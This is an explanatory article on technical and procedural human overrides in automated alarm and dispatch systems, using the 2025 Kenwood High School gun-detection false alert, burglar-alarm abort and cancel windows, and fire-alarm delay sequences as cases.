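# Technical and procedural human override in automated alarm and dispatch systems

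## What is the difference between a technical and a procedural override?

An automated alarm system watches for a danger, such as smoke, a break-in, a gun or a missile, and starts a response when it detects one. The response may be a siren, a locked door, a call to the police or a warning to every phone in a region. Sensors make mistakes, so most of these systems give somebody a way to stop the response, called an override. A technical override is part of the machine, such as a button a guard can press to stop the call to the police from going out. A procedural override is an instruction to staff, such as a rule that nobody should call the police about an alert that the security office has cancelled. Both can appear on an organisation's flow chart as the same box marked "cancel".

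### The links of an alarm chain

Software that looks for guns in schools is a convenient example because its stages are easy to tell apart. An ordinary security camera serves as the sensor. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, searches the footage for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes the version sold by Omnilert, a Virginia company. Alerts above a set threshold go to the company's monitoring staff, who review them before passing them to school security. School officials then decide whether the police need to come.

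Customers can decide how to arrange the human check. In Maryland, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's safety department validate or cancel each alert. If they validate it, they notify the county police, and a dispatcher sends officers to the school. If they cancel it, nothing more should happen. The check screens out most alerts. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that a state inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police.

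The *escalation* is the series of steps that turn an alert into a response, from the first notice to staff up to the siren or the police call. Fire and burglar alarms have the same steps in different proportions.

Real installations have branches that this single chain leaves out. In Baltimore County, principals and other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, which the district says is "for awareness purposes". They don't validate alerts, but they can telephone for help themselves. A *response path* is any route by which somebody can summon responders, including a telephone call made outside the alarm system. In October 2025, a principal's call led armed police to Kenwood High School after the safety staff had cancelled the alert.

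### The definitions and a test

A *technical override* is a control in the system that prevents or halts an automated escalation when a person uses it. A *procedural override* is a rule telling staff to stop or ignore an escalation, with nothing in the system that enforces it. If someone uses an override and the escalation can still reach responders because somebody does not know the rule or ignores it, the override is procedural, however much software it involves.

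The question applies only after a person has acted, so it doesn't address whether anyone will act in time. It also concerns people rather than faults in the machinery. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, cite the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the aircraft's nose down while the pilots fought to override it; two crashes killed 346 people. The failure of the pilots' controls to override the automation was a serious defect, but a better-informed colleague would not have fixed it.

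Jalaeian and his co-authors also rank how forcefully a technology can intervene in somebody's work. The mildest interventions display or highlight information. The next level recommends something, and the one after that interrupts the user until they acknowledge a message. Above these are the "hard stop", which lets no work continue until some condition holds, and then the takeover, in which the machine acts without the user. They wrote the ranking for displays, but it also works well for classifying cancellations. An override is procedural if colleagues merely see that the reviewer cancelled an alert, and technical if the cancellation puts a hard stop on the dispatch. An interruption falls between the two. A colleague who must click "I have read that this alert is cancelled" before opening the video almost certainly knows about the cancellation but can still phone for a dispatch, so the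 override remains procedural.

An override can pass the test and still be badly designed. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use forceful interventions sparingly, because such interventions do a lot of damage when they mislead. The same applies to overrides. If a reviewer cancels a real alarm by mistake, a hard stop on every route makes the mistake final, whereas a notice still lets a colleague who can see the gun call for help.

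### Four properties that people run together

"There is a human who can stop it" is vague because it could mean something about where the override is located, what happens if nobody acts, when the override takes effect, or how many response paths it blocks. These vary independently, so a system can do well on three of them and still dispatch the police.

The plainest difference is that a technical override sits in the system and a procedural override sits in a rule. The *default* is what the system does if nobody acts, either escalate or wait. A button can exist under either default, so a buyer who knows only that there is a button can't tell what will happen when the control room is empty.

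A control that works before a message is sent can keep it from everybody. After that, the operator can usually only send a correction, which recipients must read, believe and act on, so the override becomes procedural at the moment of sending. A late technical override can still work on a machine. A stop signal sent ten seconds late will silence a siren, although people who have heard it may already be running.

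The most often overlooked property of an override is how many response paths it closes. Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) give an exact way to examine this in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* They distinguish a proposed request, an approved request, a command, an attempt to carry out the command, and the event itself. A refusal at a checkpoint prevents the event only along routes through that checkpoint, so it does not show that the event won't happen by another route. They define a checkpoint as non-bypassable only if at least one workable route to the event exists and every workable route passes through the checkpoint.

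They then ask which groups can bring the event about. Write EA(X, a) when the group X can cause action a without needing a decision from anyone outside X. The group is minimal when no smaller group inside it could do the same:

MinimalEA(X, a) holds if EA(X, a) holds and EA(Y, a) fails for every proper subset Y of X.

For a school alarm, let a be "officers set out for the school". Through the alarm system, the minimal group is the reviewer and the police dispatcher. By telephone, it is the principal and the dispatcher. The reviewer's cancellation disables the first pair but not the second. Only the dispatcher belongs to both, so only the dispatcher's refusal would block both routes. But if a police officer works in the building, the principal may not need the dispatcher.

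Working out the groups is harder than it looks because Wu and his co-authors count maintenance, recovery and override powers among the routes. The three work for a security company and tried the method on its Havenlon protocol. The ordinary route needed five independent parties, but a route through replacing a certificate, a digital credential that authenticates a component, needed only three. Although the protocol's designers did the analysis themselves, they left unresolved whether its veto covers every route in a deployed system, and an alarm system operator with a vendor's brochure and a wiring diagram will seldom know more than they did.

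### Approval designs and veto designs

Discussion of the default goes back at least to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines that ranked ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces these levels, which are summarized below.

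| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job over for execution |
| 2 | The computer helps by listing options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the human can disregard |
| 4 | The computer picks an action, and the human decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer picks an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer picks an action and tells the human early enough to stop it |
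| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then reports it |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only when asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and chooses what to report |
| 10 | The computer chooses whether to act and whether to tell the human |

Level 5 is an *approval design*, in which nothing goes further until a person approves it. Level 6 is a *veto design*, in which the system escalates by itself unless a person stops it within a set time, called the *veto window*. The screen, the reviewer and even the buttons may be the same in both.

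Suppose a gun detector flags an umbrella while its only reviewer is away for five minutes. An approval design does not call the police, but a veto design with a sixty-second window does. If the object is a rifle, the approval design delays the call until the reviewer returns, four minutes later than the veto design would have made it. The default therefore determines which mistake can happen when the reviewer is absent, and the better choice depends on how often the alarm is false and how much harm each mistake does. Fewer than one in a hundred of Baltimore County's alerts warranted a call to the police, so an unattended veto design there would send officers on more than ninety-nine needless trips for every warranted one.

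In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, the human got only "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". For an alarm, the main problem is how much time the human has. If the veto window is shorter than the time a person needs to notice the alert, open the image and judge it, the system operates at level 7, where the human learns what the machine has already done.

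Tsamados and colleagues say that the scale as a whole has become less relevant, even to its original authors, and that nobody has supplied proper guidance for applying it to different settings. They also report complaints that it lacks empirical validation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale for having a single dimension, on which more automation always means less human control, and argues for designs with a high degree of both. That seems right for alarms. A system that escalates automatically but gives an alert operator plenty of time to intervene and a working stop button may leave that operator more control than an approval screen that demands a click every few seconds.

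Parasuraman and his co-authors had already refined the scale by splitting a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A gun detector gathers and analyses images on its own and waits for a person only before the choice of action. "Level 5" therefore describes only one step of an alarm chain. The contrast between levels 5 and 6 still holds despite the criticism if it is applied to that step alone.

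### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers often express the same contrast by saying that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that these phrases have become hopelessly ambiguous and redefine them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if a decision process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, meaning when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override that output. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

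On this account, moving from level 5 to level 6 changes the kind of role a person has, although the scale presents it as one more increment. The definitions also determine the role of a reviewer who looks at an alert and lets it pass. If the system needs the reviewer's sign-off, the reviewer is a gate, even when signing off is routine. If it doesn't, the reviewer's silence did not affect that alert, though the reviewer might have stopped a bad one.

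Baum and Laux divide corrective roles by timing. Synchronous control can change a decision before it takes effect, even if the decision has waited an hour in a queue for review. Asynchronous control, such as a weekly audit of false alarms, can only improve later decisions. Anticipatory control sets limits beforehand. Their example is emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity in advance. Setting the threshold of a gun classifier is also anticipatory control.

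Baum and Laux's taxonomy has consequences for the distinction between rules and mechanisms, though it does not mention it. Suppose a school handbook forbids staff to call the police until the safety office has approved. A teacher who has never opened the handbook can still make the call, and the police will come, so the office's approval is obligatory but not necessary. Baum and Laux's definition requires necessity, so the office does not meet it, although most people would say that the office is in the loop. The corrective role, by contrast, is too easy to fill. It requires only one possible course of events in which the intervention works, so a cancellation notice that one recipient in ten reads would meet the condition.

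Baum and Laux recognise that holding the right position achieves little by itself, so they reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who can monitor consciously and intervene to reduce the risk substantially. They also concede that the labels depend on where the analyst sets the boundaries of the process. The reviewer in the school example is a gate for "the safety office notifies the police" but not for "the police come to the school", because the principal can telephone them.

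A gate can fail when the person approves out of habit, which Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) insist amounts to no oversight. Their paper, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, sets out the taxonomy and applies it to eight university tutors who checked the chat logs of an AI learning assistant. How much the person can find out before approving also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from computability theory, where an "oracle" is a black box that answers a program's questions. In the most trivial arrangement, the human only monitors a machine that works unaided. In another, the machine completes its work, asks the human one question at the end and adopts the answer. In the most involved, the machine and human can go back and forth many times.

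A reviewer who has only a still image and two buttons is in the one-question arrangement, while one who can check another camera or radio a guard to go and look is closer to the involved arrangement. Chiodo and his co-authors warn that such set-ups can fail for reasons outside the human's control and leave the human as the scapegoat. A blurred picture combined with a short veto window would be one such reason.

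### Three hard cases

A cancel button that only sends a text message to everyone who received the alert is a procedural override. It sits in the software, it looks like a control, and the log records that somebody pressed it, but it takes effect after the alert has gone out and doesn't close any response path. Any recipient who misses the text, or reads it and disagrees, can still call the police. In the Kenwood case, The Banner reports, the inspector general found that a person zooming in on the picture on a phone could overlook the cancellation. If the same button also deleted the alert from a queue that feeds the police dispatcher automatically, it would be a technical override for that queue but still procedural for calls made from any telephone in the building.

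Suppose a button blocks the dispatch on every path, but only a supervisor may press it, and the supervisor is at lunch. The button passes the test, because the test only covers what happens after someone has used the override, and here no one is available to use it. Under a veto design, the window for blocking the dispatch runs out and the police set off. Under an approval design with the same restriction, nothing is sent out, even when the gun is real. The supervisor still counts as on the loop in Baum and Laux's causal sense, since there is a possible course of events in which the supervisor presses the button, but an absent person is in no position to intervene and so is not an overseer.

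Organisations usually patch this gap with a rule that the supervisor must name a deputy or leave the password in a drawer. The block is then technical but access to it is procedural, so the arrangement works only when somebody remembers the rule. The test therefore also needs to cover whether someone with the authority to use the override can reach it in time.

The last case is a rule that software enforces for only some users. For example, after a cancellation the alarm program might refuse to let security guards forward the alert to the police but accept the same request from administrators, who are restrained only by a handbook rule against it. The override is then technical for the guards' accounts and procedural for the administrators'. Averaging the two would be a mistake because, in Wu and colleagues' terms, the checkpoint is bypassable as soon as one workable route avoids it, and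 an administrator plus a dispatcher is such a route. Guards who carry phones could also get around the block by calling the police themselves. Anyone who can edit the list of exempt accounts can make the guards' override procedural too, without touching the button. Wu and colleagues treat that as a separate failure, in which the event still passes through the checkpoint but somebody has altered the checkpoint first.

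Mixed arrangements like these are probably normal for any alarm that summons people. Emergency services take calls from anyone, for good reason, and no manufacturer's cancel button can stop people from phoning them. Once an alert has gone to fifteen recipients, as the one at Kenwood did, the button controls only what the software does next, and everything else depends on what those fifteen people know and do. An override can be fully technical when the response is a machine on the same circuit, such as a siren or an electric lock. When the response is a patrol car, a technical override can only stop messages the system hasn't sent yet, so a designer who wants it to do more has to delay the last message until the check is over.

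## How did a cancelled alert still bring armed police to a school?

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, waiting for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged a possible gun in footage from a school camera. Human reviewers checked the images and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, police officers arrived, drew their guns and handcuffed the students. They found no weapon.

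### Nineteen minutes

Baltimore County Public Schools and the county police published a joint timeline eight days after the incident. The table separates what happened inside Omnilert's system from what happened outside it.

| Time | Inside the alert system | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review | |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it | |
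| 7:17 p.m. | No further action | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | No further action | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The reviewers were the district's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers and a Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator from the county police. The school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, called the precinct because the alert had come in after school hours.

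Less is known about the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report. According to The Banner's account of the state inspector general's findings, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The students allege that the principal then sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, according to *Omnilert*, a case summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The principal told investigators that the cancellation went unnoticed until the principal had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with the police, who said that officers had already cleared the grounds.

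Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, retells the students' account of the stop. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them and their backpacks. When the searches turned up nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Officers later showed Allen the picture that had brought them there, and several of them concluded that it looked more like a bag than a weapon, as WMAR, a Baltimore television station, reported from body camera footage. Earlier that evening, Omnilert's staff had thought the picture resembled a gun, the district's reviewers had disagreed, and the principal had been worried enough to report it.

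### Who was supposed to decide

According to Tom's Hardware, Omnilert's publicity describes a process of AI detection, human verification, and then automated notification and response. The steps happened in that order at Kenwood. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first, and a spokesperson told The Banner that the team verified it and passed it on because it closely resembled a gun in somebody's hand.

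The district had its own second check, but the notifications went out before it was complete. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Only the safety office was supposed to decide, after its review, whether to call the police. If all three of its reviewers were among the fifteen, the other twelve people received a picture of an apparent gun for information only, before anyone at the district had assessed it.

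The safety office's own call to the police followed what the previous section called an approval design. But the awareness messages needed no approval, and anyone who received one could phone for help.

It is unclear whether staff knew what "for awareness" required of them. According to an early news report reposted by FOP Lodge 4, the county police union, the principal "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, said the principal made the same call independently, after the safety office had followed protocol by not contacting the police. The district says that administrators should work directly with central safety staff, and that the principal called without knowing those staff had cleared the alert. Outsiders could read the rule both ways a few days later, so a principal looking at the picture on a phone may well have been unsure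 of it too.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained that the district's system was ineffective and that its algorithm singled out disadvantaged students and students of color. The office reported its findings in November 2025.

Omnilert's monitoring service, for which the district budgeted $560,000 a year, filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged, Matthews reports. Of the alerts that then reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both percentages cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original detections warranted that call. The students' lawsuit uses the second figure to claim a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some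 alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The distinction matters little in deciding who should receive unreviewed alerts, because a principal who gets them will almost never need to call the police.

The inspector general found that the alert was triggered by the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near hip or pocket level. The object's reflective surface also contributed. The office rejected the popular account that a computer mistook a blue bag of chips for a gun. It also found no bias in the detection, because the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagreed. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys on the bench had been white. Examining the software can't answer that question, because a person made the call.

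Notice of the cancellation arrived as a text message, which the inspector general thought was easy to overlook while zooming in on a phone. The district told investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before Omnilert went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general's office couldn't verify this. The office did establish that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given nobody individual training. Matthews adds that investigators found weaknesses in the school procedures, which let staff pass cancelled alerts to the police as if the threat might still be active.

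That last finding is hard to reconcile with the district's October statement with the police, which promised steps to make sure that staff "fully understand and follow established protocols". On the district's account, the rules were adequate and somebody had failed to follow them, but the inspector general also found fault with the rules.

The office made three recommendations. The safety office should review its protocols on how many people receive alerts. Staff should view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone sees them in the same format. And the district should hold biannual training on the alert protocols for executive staff and the county police. The district replied that the report affirmed its own internal review and that it would adopt the recommendations. By then it had retrained all administrators and its police partners, and resource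 officers had been reminded what to do after school hours.

### The competing accounts and the lawsuit

Neither the district nor Omnilert has said that the system malfunctioned. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program relies on human verification and "did what it was supposed to do". Omnilert said in October 2025 that its technology had worked as intended. The police said their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Each organisation was describing its own part in the events. The statements about the software are fair within that limit, because it flagged an object, and people reviewed it and cancelled the alert. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who asked for a review, told The Banner that when something goes badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". He later commended the schools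 and the police for their response and agreed with them on annual retraining.

The family does not accept that the response was proportionate. Davis said there was no threat to justify pointing eight guns at a 16-year-old. He said that a month later his grandson was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

Allen and three other current and former students, Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III, sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students' claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false imprisonment and negligence. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint, in which they accuse school officials of having "unleashed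 this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts. Their lawyers also allege that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun, and that Omnilert's staff, the principal and the police all missed or ignored clear evidence that there was none (*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026).

The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or any comparable system, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

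WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) reports that Omnilert apologised to the students and defended its design. The company said that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people. It also said that the school's safety staff cancelled this alert in about two minutes and that "everyone who received it was notified". This is compatible with the inspector general's findings, since a person can receive a message on their phone but miss it while looking at something else on the screen. The district declined to comment on pending litigation.

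*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of the liability of the vendor, Omnilert. The company also faces a suit making the opposite complaint, filed in May 2026 by a student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. The student alleges that Omnilert's software was running and failed to detect the gunman's weapon. Making the software less sensitive would therefore be a poor response to the Kenwood incident. The allegations in both suits are unproven, and the Maryland suit was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, with no later filing reported.

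### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

A remedy could have changed the outcome by keeping the principal from reporting the alert in the eleven minutes after the cancellation, or by catching the report in the six minutes before the first officer arrived.

The district's first choice was retraining. It now tells administrators to take any concern directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. At Kenwood, the director of school safety was one of the three people who had just cancelled the alert, so a single conversation would have ended the matter. But the principal did try to contact safety staff that evening. If the attempt came before the call to the resource officer, the principal was already doing much of what the training teaches, but nobody answered. Administrators can also forget their training. Every school in the county had Omnilert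 by spring 2024, so those who learned the rules before it went live had gone about a year and a half since then. More frequent sessions would help, and so would teaching resource officers to ask whether an alert is still active before they call a precinct, but these measures would only make it more likely that somebody remembers what to do.

Cutting the number of recipients would have worked only if the cut had included the principal. If all ten police employees had been removed from the list, the call to the resource officer would still have happened. Each extra recipient is one more person who may miss a cancellation, which is a good reason to keep the list short. But the people inside the building would have to lock doors and move students if the gun were real, and they may also recognise the football players on the bench. A district that takes principals off the list loses both advantages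 unless it has another way to reach them quickly.

Alerting everyone else only after the reviewers have finished would avoid most of that loss. On the published timeline, it would almost certainly have prevented the incident, because the reviewers would have cancelled the alert by 7:06 and the principal would have had nothing to report. The district has to do this verification itself. Omnilert's staff had already verified the Kenwood image when they forwarded it, so a contract promising "human-verified alerts" would have made no difference.

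Holding alerts back for review delays the warning to school staff when the gun is real. At Kenwood the delay would have been about two minutes, which is short compared with the six minutes between the principal's report and the arrival of the police, but could matter a great deal to someone in the same corridor as a gunman. If the reviewers are asleep or busy, the delay has no limit. The district could cap it by releasing the alert to school staff automatically after a fixed time, which would make the awareness messages a veto design. A three-minute window would have given reviewers enough time to cancel the alert on 20 October, but a one-minute window might not have. Holding alerts back also leaves fewer people to catch a reviewer's mistake, because a principal who never received an alert can't object if the safety office cancels one about a real gun.

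Another approach is to keep the same recipients and change what they see. The principal had the video open, but the news that the alert had been cancelled came separately, by text. If a cancellation notice had replaced the picture on the linked page, it would have been hard to miss for anyone looking at the page after 7:06. The inspector general's advice to use the app would give everyone the same view, but it would help only if the app put the cancellation over the image and not in a corner of the screen. The students' allegation about a screenshot points to a weakness in this approach, because Omnilert cannot update a screenshot by changing the original page. If the principal captured the image before 7:06, or if somebody forwards such a copy later, the person who receives it sees a gun alert with no sign that it was cancelled. A simple precaution would be to print "not yet verified" and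 the time across every image before review, so that the warning also appears in any copy.

These last three measures could have prevented the principal's call by changing what the principal received, but they could not have stopped it once the principal had decided to make it. The cancellation worked inside Omnilert's system, where no further action followed it. The police came because the principal phoned the resource officer, who phoned the precinct, and neither call went through Omnilert's software. Even a cancel button that locked the alert for all fifteen recipients could not have stopped those calls.

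Showing the alert's status to police dispatchers is the one remedy on the list that could have worked after 7:17. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends this, saying that police systems should log cancellations automatically, dispatchers should verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and responding officers should know when a call began with an AI alert. Ten police department employees had received the alert, and if Omnilert is right that everyone who received it also got the cancellation, the cancellation was on ten police phones while officers drove to the school. Simpson reports that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

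The officers were answering a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", and a dispatcher who hears only that has no reason to look up an Omnilert alert. So the dispatch system would have to match calls to alerts by address and time, so that any weapon report from a school brought up that school's recent alerts. It would also have to cover calls that come in through a precinct, as the one from Kenwood did. Even then, a cancellation would not justify refusing to send officers, since it shows only that reviewers saw no gun in certain images. But officers who know that a call may be based on a cancelled alert can approach four teenagers on a bench differently than if they expected a gunman.

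The Lawyers' Committee also proposes that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible when a caller is relying on the alert's picture. It is dangerous if the caller can see a gun through the window, because the response has to wait for the reviewers to agree. A dispatcher can usually tell which case it is by asking what the caller has seen in person. According to the students' account, if someone had asked the resource officer this at 7:17, the officer's honest answer would have been that they had seen only a screenshot.

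## How do alarm systems build an override into the machine?

The alert at Kenwood reached fifteen people before the district's reviewers had finished checking it. A typical home burglar alarm instead holds its message for half a minute, and a resident who enters the right code in that time stops it from being sent. Some fire alarms similarly delay the evacuation signal, while monitoring companies and crash-detecting phones delay the call for help. These designs differ most in what happens when nobody responds and in how much a person can undo after the message is sent.

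### Abort and cancel in burglar alarms

CP-01 is a voluntary standard for makers of burglar alarm panels in the United States, meant to reduce false alarms. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, began work on it in 1994. According to *Standards Keep Your Alarm Panels Under Control*, an article in Security Sales & Integration, the industry was under pressure because cities were fining alarm owners heavily or refusing to send police at all, and it had known for years that customers' errors were the leading cause of false alarms. The standard therefore gives customers several chances to correct a mistake.

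Suppose a resident comes home and forgets that the alarm is on. Opening the front door starts the *entry delay*, during which the panel beeps. If the resident doesn't enter the code in time, the siren starts and the *abort window* opens. The panel waits until that window closes before reporting the alarm to a monitoring centre, a company whose operators handle signals from many buildings and call the police when they think it necessary. The resident then has a *cancel window* of at least five minutes, during which entering the code sends the centre a request to disregard the alarm. The table uses the default settings in the Security Industry Association's *SIA CP-01-2019 Security System Standard* (2019), a draft for public review.

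| Stage | Time since the door opened | If nobody enters the code | What entering the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry delay | 0–30 seconds | The siren starts | Prevents the siren and the report |
| Abort window | 30–60 seconds | The panel reports the alarm | Silences the siren and prevents the report |
| Cancel window | From 60 seconds, for at least 5 minutes | Monitoring staff deal with the alarm | Silences the siren and sends a cancel signal |

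Aborting is a technical override. If the resident enters the code in time, the draft requires that "no alarm transmission shall occur", so staff at the monitoring centre receive no alarm to disregard. But aborting only stops the panel's own alarm from reaching the police. The panel maker Napco Security points out that the delay affects only the report, so the siren sounds from the start of the abort window. A neighbour who hears it can still phone the police.

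Cancelling an alarm is partly procedural. The panel sends the cancel signal automatically, but an operator has to notice it, match it to the right alarm and stop handling that alarm. If the operator has already asked for the police, somebody must also contact the dispatch centre, and a dispatcher must recall the car. By default, the panel announces that it has sent a cancel signal, which a resident could easily take to mean that nobody is coming. Some panels need a separate key press after the code, so a resident can silence the siren without cancelling the alarm. Monitoring software could automate part of the process by removing a cancelled alarm from the queue before an operator opens it, but this would not recall a car that is already on its way.

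The permitted length of the abort window has changed between editions. Security Sales & Integration reports that an earlier edition let installers choose a window of 15 to 45 seconds. The 2019 draft keeps the 30-second default and the 45-second maximum but drops the minimum. Its annexes, however, mention windows of up to 60 seconds, which doesn't match the main text. Installers can switch the window off for particular sensors but not for the whole system with a single setting. The earlier edition exempted fire sensors from any abort window, while the draft doesn't require one for fire, carbon monoxide or gas sensors. An installer who adds a window to a fire sensor must still satisfy the fire code.

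A burglar can force a resident to type the code that switches the alarm off. Some panels therefore accept a duress code, which appears to switch the system off while sending an alarm. Because people also trigger this feature by accident, CP-01 requires it to be off when the panel leaves the factory and forbids duress codes that are variations on the ordinary one, such as the usual digits plus one extra. Fewer residents will summon the police by mistyping, but the feature is harder to use, because a frightened resident has to remember a second code that they have probably never used.

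CP-01 also limits repeated alarms from one sensor, a feature called *swinger shutdown*. After a set number of trips, two by default and six at most, the panel automatically inhibits that sensor until a manual reset or, on some panels, until eight hours pass without another trip. At the default setting, a loose window contact that rattles in the wind will send the police at most twice, but a burglar who then climbs through the same window won't set off that contact. Other sensors in the house still work. The earlier default was a single trip, which Stan Martin of the Security Industry Alarm Coalition called one of the two most controversial parts of the standard, along with the 30-second delay.

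The 2019 draft extends the abort to people who aren't at home. An owner can choose to receive signals from certain sensors on a phone and then "withhold" them from the monitoring centre. If the owner does nothing, the panel reports the alarm when the abort timer runs out. If the owner withholds it, the panel logs the decision and notifies the centre that somebody withheld an alarm. Total Connect, an alarm app, looks similar, with a Cancel button, a Dispatch slider and a two-minute timer. But both of its controls notify the monitoring centre, so the Cancel button depends on the staff there, whereas withholding under the draft keeps the alarm from reaching them. A customer would struggle to tell from either screen which kind of override it offered.

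There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Security Today's *Security Industry Association Releases Latest Version of False Alarm Reduction Standard* (2014) reports that panels built to CP-01 have cut municipalities' false alarms by as much as 90%. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show the typical reduction. It also reflects all the standard's features together, including longer exit times, louder warnings and panic buttons that need two actions, so it can't show how much the abort window contributes.

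### Two ways of delaying a fire alarm

Normally, nobody has a chance to stop a fire alarm before it sounds. Under NFPA 72, the National Fire Protection Association's alarm code, bells and flashing lights must start within 10 seconds of a detector's signal. An alarm triggered by a sprinkler can take up to 100 seconds, because the flow sensor has 90 seconds to rule out a brief surge in the pipes (Mahoney, 2022, *The time delay between sprinkler actuation and fire alarm notification*). That delay involves no human judgement. But evacuating a full theatre or an operating room unnecessarily can itself cause harm, so the code also allows two arrangements in which staff investigate first. Each needs approval from the local authority that enforces the code.

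The *positive alarm sequence* is a veto design. When a detector trips, a signal sounds at the control panel, and trained staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge it. If they do, they get up to 180 seconds to find the cause and reset the system. The evacuation alarm starts automatically if nobody acknowledges the signal, if nobody resets the system in time, or if a second device detects a fire in the meantime. *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies*, in Consulting-Specifying Engineer, contrasts this with the *presignal feature*, in which the first signal sounds only in a constantly attended place such as a control room. This is an approval design, because somebody there must start the evacuation alarm by hand.

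To see the difference, suppose a smoke detector trips in a storeroom behind a theatre's stage. In both versions, the same guard sits beside the control panel, and timing starts when the panel sounds.

| What happens | Positive alarm sequence | Presignal, started by hand |
|---|---|---|
| The guard acknowledges at 0:10, finds stage fog and returns at 2:30 | The guard resets the panel, and the audience hears nothing | The guard leaves the evacuation alarm off, and the audience hears nothing |
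| The guard acknowledges at 0:10 and gets stuck in a lift | The evacuation alarm starts at 3:10 | The building stays silent until somebody else starts the alarm |
| The guard is still walking when smoke reaches a second detector at 1:00 | The evacuation alarm starts at 1:00 | The control room gets another signal, and the audience hears nothing |
| The guard is away and returns after ten minutes | The evacuation alarm starts at 0:15 | The audience hears nothing for ten minutes, unless somebody else intervenes |

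When the guard is present and the smoke is harmless, neither design interrupts the audience. If something happens to the guard, the positive alarm sequence allows at most 195 seconds of silence (15 to acknowledge the alarm and 180 to investigate), while the manual form of presignal has no time limit. Rietz (2017), in *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification*, a guide by a fire alarm designer, confirms that the code sets no deadline for the human action.

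A person who sees the fire also has less power to start the evacuation alarm in the presignal building. According to Rietz, pulling a fire alarm handle there sends a signal to the control room but doesn't start the evacuation alarm, so designers must provide a separate control to start it. In the positive alarm sequence, the handle would count as a second device and start the alarm at once. Until 2022 the code kept handles out of the sequence. Since then, the local authority can let a building treat a pulled handle as a first signal that staff may investigate, so someone who has seen flames may have to wait for a guard to confirm them.

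If a presignal system is connected to an outside monitoring service, the first signal must go there immediately, as the U.S. Fire Administration's *Fire Alarms & Detection* (2012) explains. The guard controls the warning to the occupants but cannot block the call to the fire service. Firefighters typically set out on that first signal. In the case of the missing guard, they might arrive at a theatre full of people who still haven't heard an alarm, and start the evacuation themselves.

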